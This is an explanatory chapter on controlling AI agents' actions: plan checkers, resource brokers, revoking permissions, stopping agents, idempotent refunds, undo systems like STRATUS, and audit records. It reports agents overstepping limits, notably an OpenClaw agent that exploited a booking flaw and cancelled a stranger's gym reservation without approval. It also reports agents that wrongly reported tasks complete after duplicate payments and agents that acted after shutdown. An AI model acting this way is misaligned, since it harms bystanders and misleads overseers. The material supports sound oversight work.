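Suppose the only full sequence allowed is select, review, redirect, and the agent has just selected a version. It may continue with a review and then redirect the traffic. If a new plan would redirect the traffic immediately, the checker rejects it before any traffic moves. The checker also requires that the new step use no more resources than the goal above it, drop no outstanding duty, and not replace the original goal with an easier one. Under the bad plan in Zhu and Wang's example, the task would count as finished as soon as "production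 responds".

The checker gives one of four answers:

- **Allow:** the new step becomes part of the plan.
- **Deny:** the step definitely breaks a condition.
- **Indeterminate:** the checker can't tell, perhaps because a fact is missing or the plan is too large to analyse.
- **Reauthorize:** the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check, so the task stays suspended until the remaining plan passes under current conditions.

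Only "allow" lets the agent continue, and the system still checks each action again just before it takes effect.

Whether the checker allows the invoice agent's renewal depends on the vocabulary of the task contract. If the company has defined "enter an agreement" as an action and left it out of the allowed sequences, the checker denies the renewal. If the vocabulary has no term that covers the renewal, the checker can't authorise it. But if the only relevant action is "pay vendor", the renewal looks like any other payment and the checker allows it. Zhu and Wang assume that a trusted program translates each request faithfully into the vocabulary, but that translation is the main difficulty in this example.

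### What the 96 cases show

Zhu and Wang tested the checker on 48 pairs of short workflows. In each pair, one version stayed within the task and the other drifted out of it. They compared it with five simpler methods, and all six completed the 48 legitimate versions.

| What the method checks | Drifted cases stopped in time, out of 48 | Cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each action is on a list | 4 | 33 |
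| The actions and resources assigned to each goal | 9 | 33 |
| The stated purpose of each step | 9 | 33 |
| The final result | 4 | 33 |
| The whole sequence, past and planned | 37 | 0 |
| The full set of conditions | 48 | 0 |

The large improvement comes from checking sequences instead of single actions. The full check stopped 11 more cases than the sequence check. Of these, five expanded the agent's resources, five relied on an outdated check and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. This difference was almost inevitable, because Zhu and Wang designed the sequence check without access to the information needed to catch those cases.

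Every decision produces a receipt, which is created outside the model and records the request, the decision and any result. A separate program, which shares no decision code with the checker, replayed 867 receipts and reached the same results in all 96 cases. It also rejected all 2,692 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. In 1,631 of these they had recalculated the hashes, so the program had to detect the falsification by checking the contents against the rules. This is good evidence that the checker follows its specification, but not that the specification describes the task correctly, since both programs start from the same task contract.

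The setting is far from open-ended work, because Zhu and Wang fixed every action, fact and limit in advance and gave each task a single principal. They also wrote the drifting steps themselves, so the results don't show how often a real agent drifts or whether it can describe its plans in the required form. They modeled the general shape of half the workflows on public tests of agents, but used none of those tests' prompts or results.

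The checker is also limited by the number of possible action orders. If two subgoals can run at the same time, it examines every order in which their actions could occur. Two subgoals with six actions each have 12! / (6! × 6!) = 924 possible orders. The checker handles at most 256 for a combined goal, so without further rules about the order it would return "indeterminate". Speed is less of a problem, since a typical decision on a new step took 84 microseconds.

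### When a purchase brings new powers

Suppose a manager approves the renewal. The vendor takes the payment and provides an account whose administrator key can sign agreements in the company's name. The manager has approved a purchase, but nobody has decided whether an agent that pays invoices should be able to sign agreements.

Zhu and Wang's *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) addresses this gap. In their example, an agent may spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The payment, the order and the delivery receipt are all in order, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. They propose to authorise the resource again after delivery, based on what it can actually do:

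1. A broker, a program that stands between the agent and the provider, receives the resource and puts it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
2. Another program asks the provider what the resource can do, instead of relying on the product description.
3. The broker compares those powers with the task's limits, taking into account everything the agent already has. If they fit, it gives the agent a reference to the resource but keeps the credential.
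4. Each time the agent wants to use the resource, the broker issues a permit for one exact action.
5. At the moment the action takes effect, the broker checks the permit against current rules and marks it as used.

The last two operations have to happen as one indivisible step, because if the broker marked the permit as used a second later, two copies of the same request could both get through. The permit also has an expiry time and records the versions of the rules the broker issued it under, so a policy change invalidates it.

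A spending limit can't replace this process. An agent allowed one helper could register four under different names without spending anything. Limits on single resources aren't enough either, because a company may allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both.

If the company cancels the subscription and receives a refund, the administrator key may still work. Zhu and Wang's system therefore keeps counting the account against the agent's limits until the broker has blocked the account or has reliable evidence that nobody can use it.

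The paper proves eight safety properties. For example, delivery alone never makes a resource usable, splitting an order doesn't evade a limit, and a retry after a crash can't activate the same resource twice. The proofs rest on eleven assumptions, including that nothing bypasses the broker, that the provider's information is genuine, that the broker recognises different names for the same owner, and that it treats any unknown power as if it were as broad as possible. A vendor that accepts an ordinary key from anyone who holds it would not meet these assumptions unless only the broker held that key.

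In tests, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 more cases with real software containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. The researchers wrote these small test sets themselves, so the main contribution is the separation between buying something and being allowed to use it.

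### The life of a permission

A permission can remain valid after the reason for granting it is gone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay and notes that an expiry time solves only part of the problem, because a task may end before its token expires. A company can define the states a permission can be in and test each change from one state to another.

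| Change of state | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Granted to in use | The agent requests a payment that the permission covers | The payment goes through, but one to another vendor fails |
| In use to suspended | The company changes its payment policy | The next payment fails |
| Suspended to in use | The remaining plan passes a check under the new policy | A new payment goes through, but a permit issued under the old policy fails |
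| Any live state to expired | Time runs out or the task ends | A payment that would have succeeded earlier fails |
| Any live state to revoked | Someone withdraws the permission | The original token fails, and so do any tokens derived from it |
| Expired or revoked to in use | Nothing should cause this | The agent repeats its reasons and gets no access without a new grant |

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) used a system called PORTICO to test what happens when an agent tries to reuse expired access. In one task, a coding agent has to copy a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and a test, and requests access to the second file when it needs it. After the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second file and refuses if the agent tries to use its old access again.

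Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other system allowed all ten. Both were equally successful at the tasks. Ten attempts is a small number, but PORTICO applies a fixed rule when it refuses.

Telling the agent when its authority changes helps, but doesn't replace enforcement. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost authority or had it changed partway through a task. When the agents were told of the change, at most one unauthorised completion remained for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but Gemma still had 10, down from 34.

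Today's access systems often don't record the task. OAuth is the common standard that one service uses to let another act for a user. McGuinness's *mission bound oauth profile* notes that under an existing OAuth extension for detailed requests, two tokens issued ten minutes apart for the same task share nothing that identifies it. *OAuth Mission* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes to store the approved task as a lasting record and to issue tokens only while the task's state allows it. The states, listed in McGuinness's *mission bound oauth*, are active, suspended, completed, revoked and expired. The proposal is a draft that has not been adopted as a standard, and it leaves the enforcement of each action to a separate, optional layer. Without that layer, a service might keep accepting a token issued just before the task was suspended.

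### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

Suppose the invoice agent delegates the renewal to a scheduling service and gives it a token.

| Time | Event | Is the agent running? | Can the renewal still happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent schedules the renewal for 14:30, with a token valid until 15:00 | Yes | Yes |
| 14:10 | An engineer stops the agent | No | Yes |
| 14:30 | The scheduling service uses the token and the vendor accepts | No | It has happened |

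If the engineer had also revoked the token at 14:10, and the vendor had learned of this before 14:30, the renewal would have failed. But revoking the token alone would have left the agent running, and it might have found another token, as the agent at PocketOS did. Revocation would also have come too late if the vendor had accepted the request at 14:05. Engineers therefore need to stop the agent and revoke the token, and then find out what is still under way.

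Even a command to stop does not reliably stop an agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In each of them, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same step could run during the pause, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. The problem did not show up on more ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

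Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each sign of a successful shutdown leaves open.

| What the engineer sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | Queued work and delegated tasks may continue |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Tokens, timers and remote tasks may still act |
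| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens and accepted requests may still take effect |

They propose that each service that carries out actions install its own block on the withdrawn authority and account for work it has received or passed on. The overall status of the authority is then "ended", "still live" or "unknown". A service that doesn't reply counts as "unknown", never as "ended". In their simulated tests, the three runs without such a block accepted a late action that the agent had already scheduled, and the four runs with one rejected it.

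The block has to be narrow enough not to stop unrelated work. If the legal department also uses the scheduling service, shutting it down would stop work that has nothing to do with the invoice agent. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user called Alice cancels her agent's planning of a picnic. Every permission for the picnic should end at once, while the agent's other tasks continue. To do this, the system must be able to match each token to its task.

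### Interruptions and unclear tasks

Strict re-authorisation interrupts useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. A program can handle some of the repeat checks. Zhu and Wang's system for subgoals suspends a task when a policy changes, but the task can resume without a person if the remaining plan still passes. The company also decides which changes should suspend an agent. For example, the invoice agent should be suspended for a new payment limit but not for a vendor's new logo.

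Hiding options that the agent is not allowed to use can also reduce wasted attempts. In a small comparison, Santos-Grueiro found that showing an agent a broad range of possible requests raised the number of blocked requests from 67 to 84. No forbidden action ran in either case.

Describing an agent's task is harder than describing the access it needs. McGuinness, in *open world oauth still needs mission shaping*, gives the example of an agent preparing a renewal that discovers it needs billing history from another system. Someone has to decide whether the billing history is part of the approved task or needs a new approval. OAuth can show which access the agent requests, but not whether the approved task covers it.

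In *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the agent proposes what it intends to do, and an authority approves and adds to the proposal. This means people don't have to write the proposal from scratch. But the approver has to notice what is missing or too broad, which is difficult for the same reasons that people miss errors in plausible plans.

The description "Pay approved invoices" doesn't settle whether the invoice agent may pay a vendor's invoice for next year's subscription. The payment is routine work, but it also renews the agreement, which is a new commitment. A rule against new commitments would stop this payment only if someone had labelled the invoice correctly. Naming a few events that always need a person's approval, such as a new agreement, a new recipient or a new credential, is probably more practical than defining the whole purpose of the job. The company also needs someone who can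 answer before the subscription lapses, because the agent will correctly wait for approval.

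## Retries, undo and repair

The kettle shop's agent asks the payment service to refund 80 dollars and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the payment service may have sent the money and its reply was lost. Trying again could send the customer 160 dollars in total, while giving up could leave them with nothing. Neither an approval nor a fixed check settles whether to retry, because the refund has already passed both.

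The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request return the first result instead of running the action twice.

### One refund through a crash

Cloudflare, which hosts other companies' software, builds these keys into agents' tools through *Actions*, part of its toolkit for building agents. Cloudflare records each action as a row in a ledger that survives crashes. It marks the row "pending" before the action runs and "settled" once it succeeds. If the agent later requests the same action with the same key, Cloudflare returns the stored result.

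Suppose the shop's program crashes at the worst moment.

| Time | Event | Ledger row | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Cloudflare records the refund | Pending | $0 |
| 14:00:01 | The program sends the request to the payment service | Pending | $0 |
| 14:00:02 | The payment service refunds the customer | Pending | $80 |
| 14:00:03 | The program crashes before the reply arrives | Pending | $80 |

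When the program restarts, the agent finds an unanswered complaint and asks for the refund again. What the customer receives depends on where the shop uses an idempotency key.

| Key | What happens on the retry | Total sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | The new request has a new identifier, so the ledger finds no match and the refund runs | $160 |
| In the ledger only | For five minutes the agent gets an error saying the refund is pending; after that, the refund runs again | $160 |
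| In the ledger and at the payment service | After five minutes the request goes out again, but the payment service recognises the key and returns the first result | $80 |

The ledger alone can't prevent the second payment because it doesn't record what the payment service did. Cloudflare promises that an action with a key happens at most once "on the happy path", meaning when nothing crashes. It treats the developer's choice of a key as an assurance that the action is safe to repeat. Developers can turn off the automatic re-run, and the agent then keeps getting the "pending" error until somebody investigates.

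A slow reply is riskier than a crash because the agent can retry without waiting five minutes. Cloudflare gives each action 30 seconds by default. If the payment service takes 40 seconds to reply, Cloudflare deletes the ledger row after 30, and the agent can retry before the reply arrives. Only a key that the payment service recognises prevents a double refund.

The choice of key matters too. Cloudflare recommends a stable identifier, such as an order number, and warns against timestamps and random values, which change with each attempt. But if the customer later complains that the kettle's filter is missing, the shop may agree to refund another 20 dollars on the same order. If the key is the order number, Cloudflare returns the result of the first refund and no money moves, though the agent may tell the customer that the refund went through. The complaint number would be a better key. The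 first example in Cloudflare's documentation is a refund tool without a key.

### Waiting for a supervisor

With Cloudflare's tool, a shop can require a supervisor's approval only for refunds above 100 dollars. If the agent requests a refund of 250 dollars while the supervisor is online, it can pause mid-conversation until they answer. Otherwise, Cloudflare can store the request and end the agent's turn (its work in response to one message). When the supervisor approves the refund from a dashboard the next morning, Cloudflare runs it once, even if they click "approve" twice. The agent then continues, even if the customer has closed the page.

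Cloudflare gives the dashboard the exact input, such as the order and the amount, along with a summary and a risk rating from the developer. Cloudflare doesn't describe any automatic check that the facts are still the same in the morning, or an expiry time for stored requests. If a colleague has refunded the order by hand overnight, the refund tool has to check for this before it pays.

Developers can also declare which permissions an action needs, such as `billing:refund`. By default, every turn has all permissions, so the declaration has no effect until the developer adds a rule to restrict them. In Cloudflare's example, that rule appears to read the user's role from the incoming request. A real shop should take the role from its own login records, because otherwise anyone who can edit the request could claim to be an administrator.

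### Why "unknown" is different from "failed"

A refund passes through several states, and each allows different next steps.

| State | What the shop knows | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked for a refund | The policy or a supervisor allows or refuses it |
| Approved | This exact refund has permission | The program checks the preconditions and sends it |
| Sent | The request is on its way | The program waits for a reply |
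| Confirmed | The payment service reports that it paid | Nothing, unless the refund turns out to be wrong |
| Failed | The payment service reports that no money moved | The program may try again |
| Outcome unknown | No reliable reply has arrived | Someone finds out what happened |
| Repaired | Someone has corrected the effect and checked the result | The shop tells the customer |

A program that records every timeout as "failed" will retry refunds that already went through. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action does no harm, or if the receiving service removes duplicates.

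An alternative is to let the agent check whether an action took effect before retrying it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, which had to complete tasks such as billing customers while the simulator introduced faults. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent a second request before the first took effect.

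Li proves that waiting longer doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the agent's rule is to wait ten minutes, look for the refund and send it again if it isn't there. The rule works if the first request was lost. But if the request is stuck in a queue for eleven minutes, the agent also finds no refund, sends a second request, and both go through. Whatever waiting time the agent uses, a longer delay causes a duplicate, unless the payment service guarantees a maximum delay. In runs with widely varying delays, agents that waited up to an hour before checking completed 84 percent of tasks without duplicates and took 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys, agents completed 92 percent without duplicates, in about a minute.

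Across all the faults, offering keys everywhere cut duplicates from 28 percent of runs to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The shop's program should therefore create and keep the key, instead of leaving that to the model. The services were simulated and Li chose the mix of faults, so the 28 percent doesn't show how often real agents pay twice.

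Two other results are relevant to who should handle an unknown outcome. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager who read the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment. Agents duplicated fewer actions on services that offered no way to check (13 percent) than on those that did (about 30 percent). When they could not check, agents usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened.

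In *Agent libOS* (2026), a research system for running agents, an unknown outcome blocks any automatic retry until a comparison of records provides enough evidence of what happened. At the shop, somebody has to make that comparison when the program can't. The engineer who restarts the crashed program may not have access to the payment service's records, but a person on the payments team does and can also call the payment company. That person should be responsible for every refund in the "unknown" state and have a list of those refunds that doesn't depend on the agent's reports.

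### Restoring, delaying and compensating

Once the shop knows that a refund went wrong, it can recover in several ways, which *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, groups by what they reverse. A system may restore a fact in the agent's memory, unwind a half-finished task, or undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The survey describes outside effects as the most important to undo and reports that agents can rarely undo them.

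**Restoring a saved state** works for things the shop controls completely, such as files or a test database. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment together, and records failed attempts so the agent can try something else.

Restoring a saved state doesn't undo an action that has reached the outside world. If the shop returns its agent and database to their state at 13:59, the customer still has the 80 dollars, but the shop no longer has a record of the refund. The agent may then issue the refund again, and may word the request slightly differently, so that the payment service treats it as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests on five agent frameworks in which restoring a saved state led to a double payment, and warns that restoring can also revive permissions that should have ended. According to Li, *AgentRewind* avoids some of these problems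 by treating calls to outside services as irreversible and replaying their recorded results.

**Delaying the effect** of an action leaves time to cancel it. Railway, for example, holds deleted volumes for 48 hours. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that collects an agent's changes and outgoing messages in a holding area and examines them together before releasing them. Examining them together can reveal a problem that no single step shows, such as an agent reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider. In 15 scripted trials, discarding the held changes took a median of 4 milliseconds.

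A delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the shop holds all refunds until six in the evening, and a customer calls the next morning because the money went to the wrong card. The hold has then made customers wait without preventing the mistake. A delay also doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs the result to continue, such as the booking number for a hotel it has just reserved.

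**Compensating actions** offset an earlier action that can't simply be undone. The idea comes from databases, where long transactions can block shorter ones. To prevent this, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. If any step fails, the system runs compensating transactions to correct the steps that have already taken effect.

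Suppose the customer wants a new kettle instead of a refund. The agent reserves one from stock, charges 5 dollars for faster delivery and tries to book a courier. If no courier is available, the agent refunds the 5 dollars and releases the kettle. This nearly restores the starting point, but the customer's card statement shows two entries, and another shopper may have seen "out of stock" while the kettle was reserved and bought one elsewhere.

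Compensation can fail in worse ways, and arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists several. The refund of the 5 dollars may fail because the customer has closed the card. If the first charge timed out, it may still go through after the agent has refunded it. The agent also can't retract an email, so if it has already written "your new kettle arrives tomorrow", it can only send an apology. Steps that can't be undone should come after everything that might still fail.

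### Agents that repair cloud services

Some agents repair other software. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that fix failures in cloud services without human involvement. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work.

The central rule is that a repair must not leave the system worse than it was. To apply it, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

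μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS then treats each attempted repair as a unit:

1. It records the current state and its severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
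4. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and the severity climbs to 30, so STRATUS undoes the installation and the severity returns to 15. Since every attempt ends at or below the level where it started, the severity between attempts never exceeds the original level.

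Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected component's current state on a stack. To undo a repair, its undo agent works back through the stack from the newest entry, restoring one component at a time. STRATUS blocks actions that can't be undone, or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

The guarantee depends on a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge isn't possible for every change, particularly those that involve outside services. The guarantee also covers only what the score measures, and deleting a year of old invoices might not trigger an alert for months. Severity still reaches 30 while the faulty version is running. Customers would notice this, although Chen and colleagues call such values "hidden" because the other agents don't see them.

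Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on repair problems from two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS solved 69 percent of the AIOpsLab problems, compared with 46 percent for the next best agent, and 50 percent of the ITBench problems, compared with 9 percent. They also switched off parts of the system to measure the effect of undo.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved, out of 13 | ITBench problems solved, out of 18 |
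|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the changes from the failed attempt. On ITBench, the undo made no difference, because restarting the failed programs was enough to clear eight of the 18 simulated faults. Restarting wouldn't repair a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting. The strong evidence for the undo therefore comes from the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

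Some of the same researchers built a harder test, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), and ran STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired the failure in 78.5 percent of runs, the best result of any agent, which the researchers credit to its ability to undo and retry. When they added minor, unrelated disturbances, as in a real data centre, its success rate fell to 61 percent. Claude Code, which doesn't have STRATUS's undo agent, stayed at about 76 percent with the same model. So undo doesn't seem to determine how many failures a stronger model can repair. It may still limit the damage from failed repairs, which these success rates don't measure.

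Other successors deal with effects beyond the cloud platform. Planarian, one of the systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares, restores local files from a snapshot and runs recorded compensating actions for changes elsewhere. It works only if those actions exist and succeed. AgentTrace repairs the agent's own run, which doesn't correct anything the agent has already done to other people. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that AgentTrace raised the success rate on a set of computer tasks from 52 to 69 percent.

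### A stranger's place in a gym class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had used an agent, OpenClaw, to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation moved Andrew up to third. The agent described this as a test in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

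Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it replied, "I have no way to restore them." According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the person would have to rejoin at the end of the list, behind Andrew. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told them what had happened. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed in its notice on the case that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

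Losing a place on a waiting list is a small loss, but it clearly harmed someone who had no part in the task. The agent had enough access to cancel the reservation but not to repair the damage. Restoring Andrew's computer would not have helped, and adding the person to the end of the list would have been poor compensation. STRATUS's rule against actions without an undo would have blocked the cancellation, but only if someone had already worked out that rejoining the list doesn't restore a person's place in it.

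Andrew was the responsible principal because the agent was acting for him, but he couldn't repair the list either. The gym or its software supplier probably could. He sensibly had the agent report the security flaw to the supplier, but fixing the flaw wouldn't give the stranger their place back. Someone also had to ask the gym to restore the place and tell the stranger.

### What recovery ownership has to specify

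The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to ensure people can review agents' actions, stop them and, where necessary, reverse them. It didn't specify who should reverse them, how quickly, or when the agent may start again. The shop could write down the following for the refund agent.

| What to specify | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| A named role | The payments manager on duty, with a named deputy |
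| The power to stop the work | May switch off all refunds by the agent without asking anyone |
| A deadline | Settles every unknown refund within an hour and tells affected customers the same day |
| A rehearsed procedure | A written procedure that the team practises every three months |
| A condition for resuming | No unknown refunds left, the cause corrected, and a test refund that survives a crash |

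It is better to name a role than only a person, because people take holidays and leave their jobs. The duty list should still show who holds the role at any moment. The power to stop the work has to include revoking the agent's access. The manager also needs access to the payment service's records and permission to spend the shop's money.

The deadline should run from when the system records an unknown outcome, not from the first complaint. At PocketOS, about two days passed before anyone who could restore the data took charge. An hour may be too short if the payment company is slow to answer, so the shop should also decide who takes over when the manager misses the deadline.

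Rehearsal matters because people under pressure can make things worse, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the working code from seven servers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing recovery procedures and identifying irreversible effects before switching a change on. The shop can practise on a test account. An engineer crashes the program just after the payment service sends an 80-dollar refund, and the payments manager has to find the refund, confirm that the money was sent, and make sure the agent doesn't send it again.

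The condition for resuming needs the most care, because a system can look healthy while the fault remains. In Clark and colleagues' tests without added disturbances, STRATUS repaired the failure in 62 percent of the runs in which it had misdiagnosed the cause. Such repairs help during an outage, but they are weak evidence that anyone has found the fault. The payments manager, not the agent, should therefore decide when refunds start again. If the agent resumes too early, it may retry refunds that the payments team is still trying to trace.

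## Records that let an outsider reconstruct an action

The payments manager who traces a missing refund works for the shop, so she can look up the payment and ask colleagues what they remember. A customer's bank, an insurer or a regulator usually has only the records that the shop hands over, perhaps months later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) defines what such records must contain. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether it broke the company's rules and who was responsible.

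### Five properties of a usable record

| Property | The auditor's question | How the shop's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a blocked first attempt, after which the agent tried a smaller amount |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | It has no field for a supervisor's approval |
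| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names only "refund-agent-7" |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | An administrator can edit old entries unnoticed |

Nian and colleagues measure each property by coverage and fidelity. For action recoverability, coverage is the share of actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of required details recorded for each logged action. If the agent issued 200 refunds and the log contains 190, each with six of eight required details, coverage is 95 percent and fidelity is 75 percent. A dashboard that reported only coverage would still show 95 percent if the log omitted every refund amount.

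An auditor who compares the log with a rule may find that the action complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't show which. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry contains, the question stays open however many entries there are. For example, a shop that requires approval for refunds above 100 dollars but doesn't log approvals can't use its log to show that anyone followed the rule. Before launch, a company can therefore list its rules and make sure the log has the fields needed to check each one. This works only for rules a machine can check, which excludes rules such as "don't reveal who the customer is."

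### Before, during and after the action

Nian and colleagues argue that a company needs to look for gaps in its records before an agent starts, create records while it runs, and piece together the surviving evidence afterwards. Inspecting code in advance doesn't show what an agent will do, and an investigator can't recover a detail that nobody captured. Their evidence comes from three tools they helped build.

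One scanner checks an agent's code for weaknesses before deployment. In six well-known open-source projects, it produced 617 security warnings, 269 of them critical, though only 134 were in its highest confidence tier. About 64 percent of the warnings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A project with insecure tools may well keep poor records too, but the scan didn't measure the records, so this evidence is indirect.

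An enforcement point called Aegis checks each tool call while the agent runs and signs a record of the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the one to 30 seconds a model takes to respond. A company that already has an enforcement point can therefore get good records with little extra delay.

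Afterwards, an investigator may have only a text that several agents wrote together. The third tool slightly biases each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can later detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 21.5 to 24.5 percent correctly, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. That accuracy is too low to justify holding an agent's owner responsible. The method would also be more useful for investigating a leaked email than a refund, which leaves hardly any text.

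Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system, and that they studied only open-source projects.

### Why logs tend to name only the last agent

Aegis records which agent sent a request more reliably than who initiated the work. In the larger shop, the head of customer service authorised a planning agent, which started the refund agent. The enforcement point receives the refund agent's request and credential. The planning agent handed over the work earlier, perhaps on another machine or at another company, and that exchange never passed through the enforcement point. The log can therefore show only the refund agent's request, unless the request includes a record of the earlier steps. Nian and colleagues leave open how to capture the whole chain of delegation when agent frameworks record events in different formats.

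*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each request include an identifier shared by every step of the task, a reference to the event that led to the request, and a list of everyone who passed the work on. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, and an auditor uses the identifiers to link those records.

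In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. With linked records, the user could find out which of the three agents departed from the instruction and ask the right company for a refund.

### Three drafts, none of them a standard

The architecture is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Two other drafts, both from August 2026, cover the records themselves. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format with hash-linked entries. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes logging the decision to allow or refuse an action instead of the action itself.

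| Draft | What creates a record | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Tool calls, responses, decisions, delegations, requests for human help, errors | Detecting later changes to the log | Parameters appear only as hashes |
| B | Every decision to allow or refuse a request | Refusals, and permissions that nobody used | Systems that never ask for permission |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Instructions, actions, delegations, changes of permission | Following a task across companies | Services that refuse to keep records |

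All three are individual submissions without formal standing, and they expire in February or March 2027 unless someone renews them. Sharif's is marked "Standards Track", which is only the status its author hopes for. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined in July.

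B proposes logging decisions, which covers a case that ordinary logs of actions miss. If a supervisor approves a 250-dollar refund and the agent crashes before sending it, the decision log still records the approval and its later expiry, so an auditor can tell that the customer never received money the shop had agreed to pay. The log also records refusals. According to B, few systems keep these and almost none sign them.

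B also warns that matching logs don't prove the approval came before the refund. If the shop's log and the payment service's log show the same amount and card, both sides recorded the same refund, but someone may have written the approval after the money moved. To prove the order, the enforcement point could create an unpredictable code with each approval, and the payment service could refuse any refund without one. If the payment service stores the code with the refund, the approval must have come first. Each code should work only once and expire soon, like any approval of one exact action.

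Sharif relies more on timing rules. For systems the EU classes as high-risk, the log needs one entry before any action that moves money or changes an outside system, and another afterwards. Sharif argues that a log written only afterwards can't show that any check took place before the action. However, the order is recorded in the entry's own label, so an auditor still needs B's code or an outside timestamp to confirm it.

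### A sample record for one refund

The record below, for the 80-dollar refund on the coffee machine, combines ideas from the drafts. It has two entries, one for the decision and one for the result, because nobody knows the result yet when the enforcement point allows the refund.

| Field | Entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | Decision | The head of customer service, by name | Responsible principal |
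| Delegation chain | Decision | Head of customer service, planning agent, refund agent | Responsible principal |
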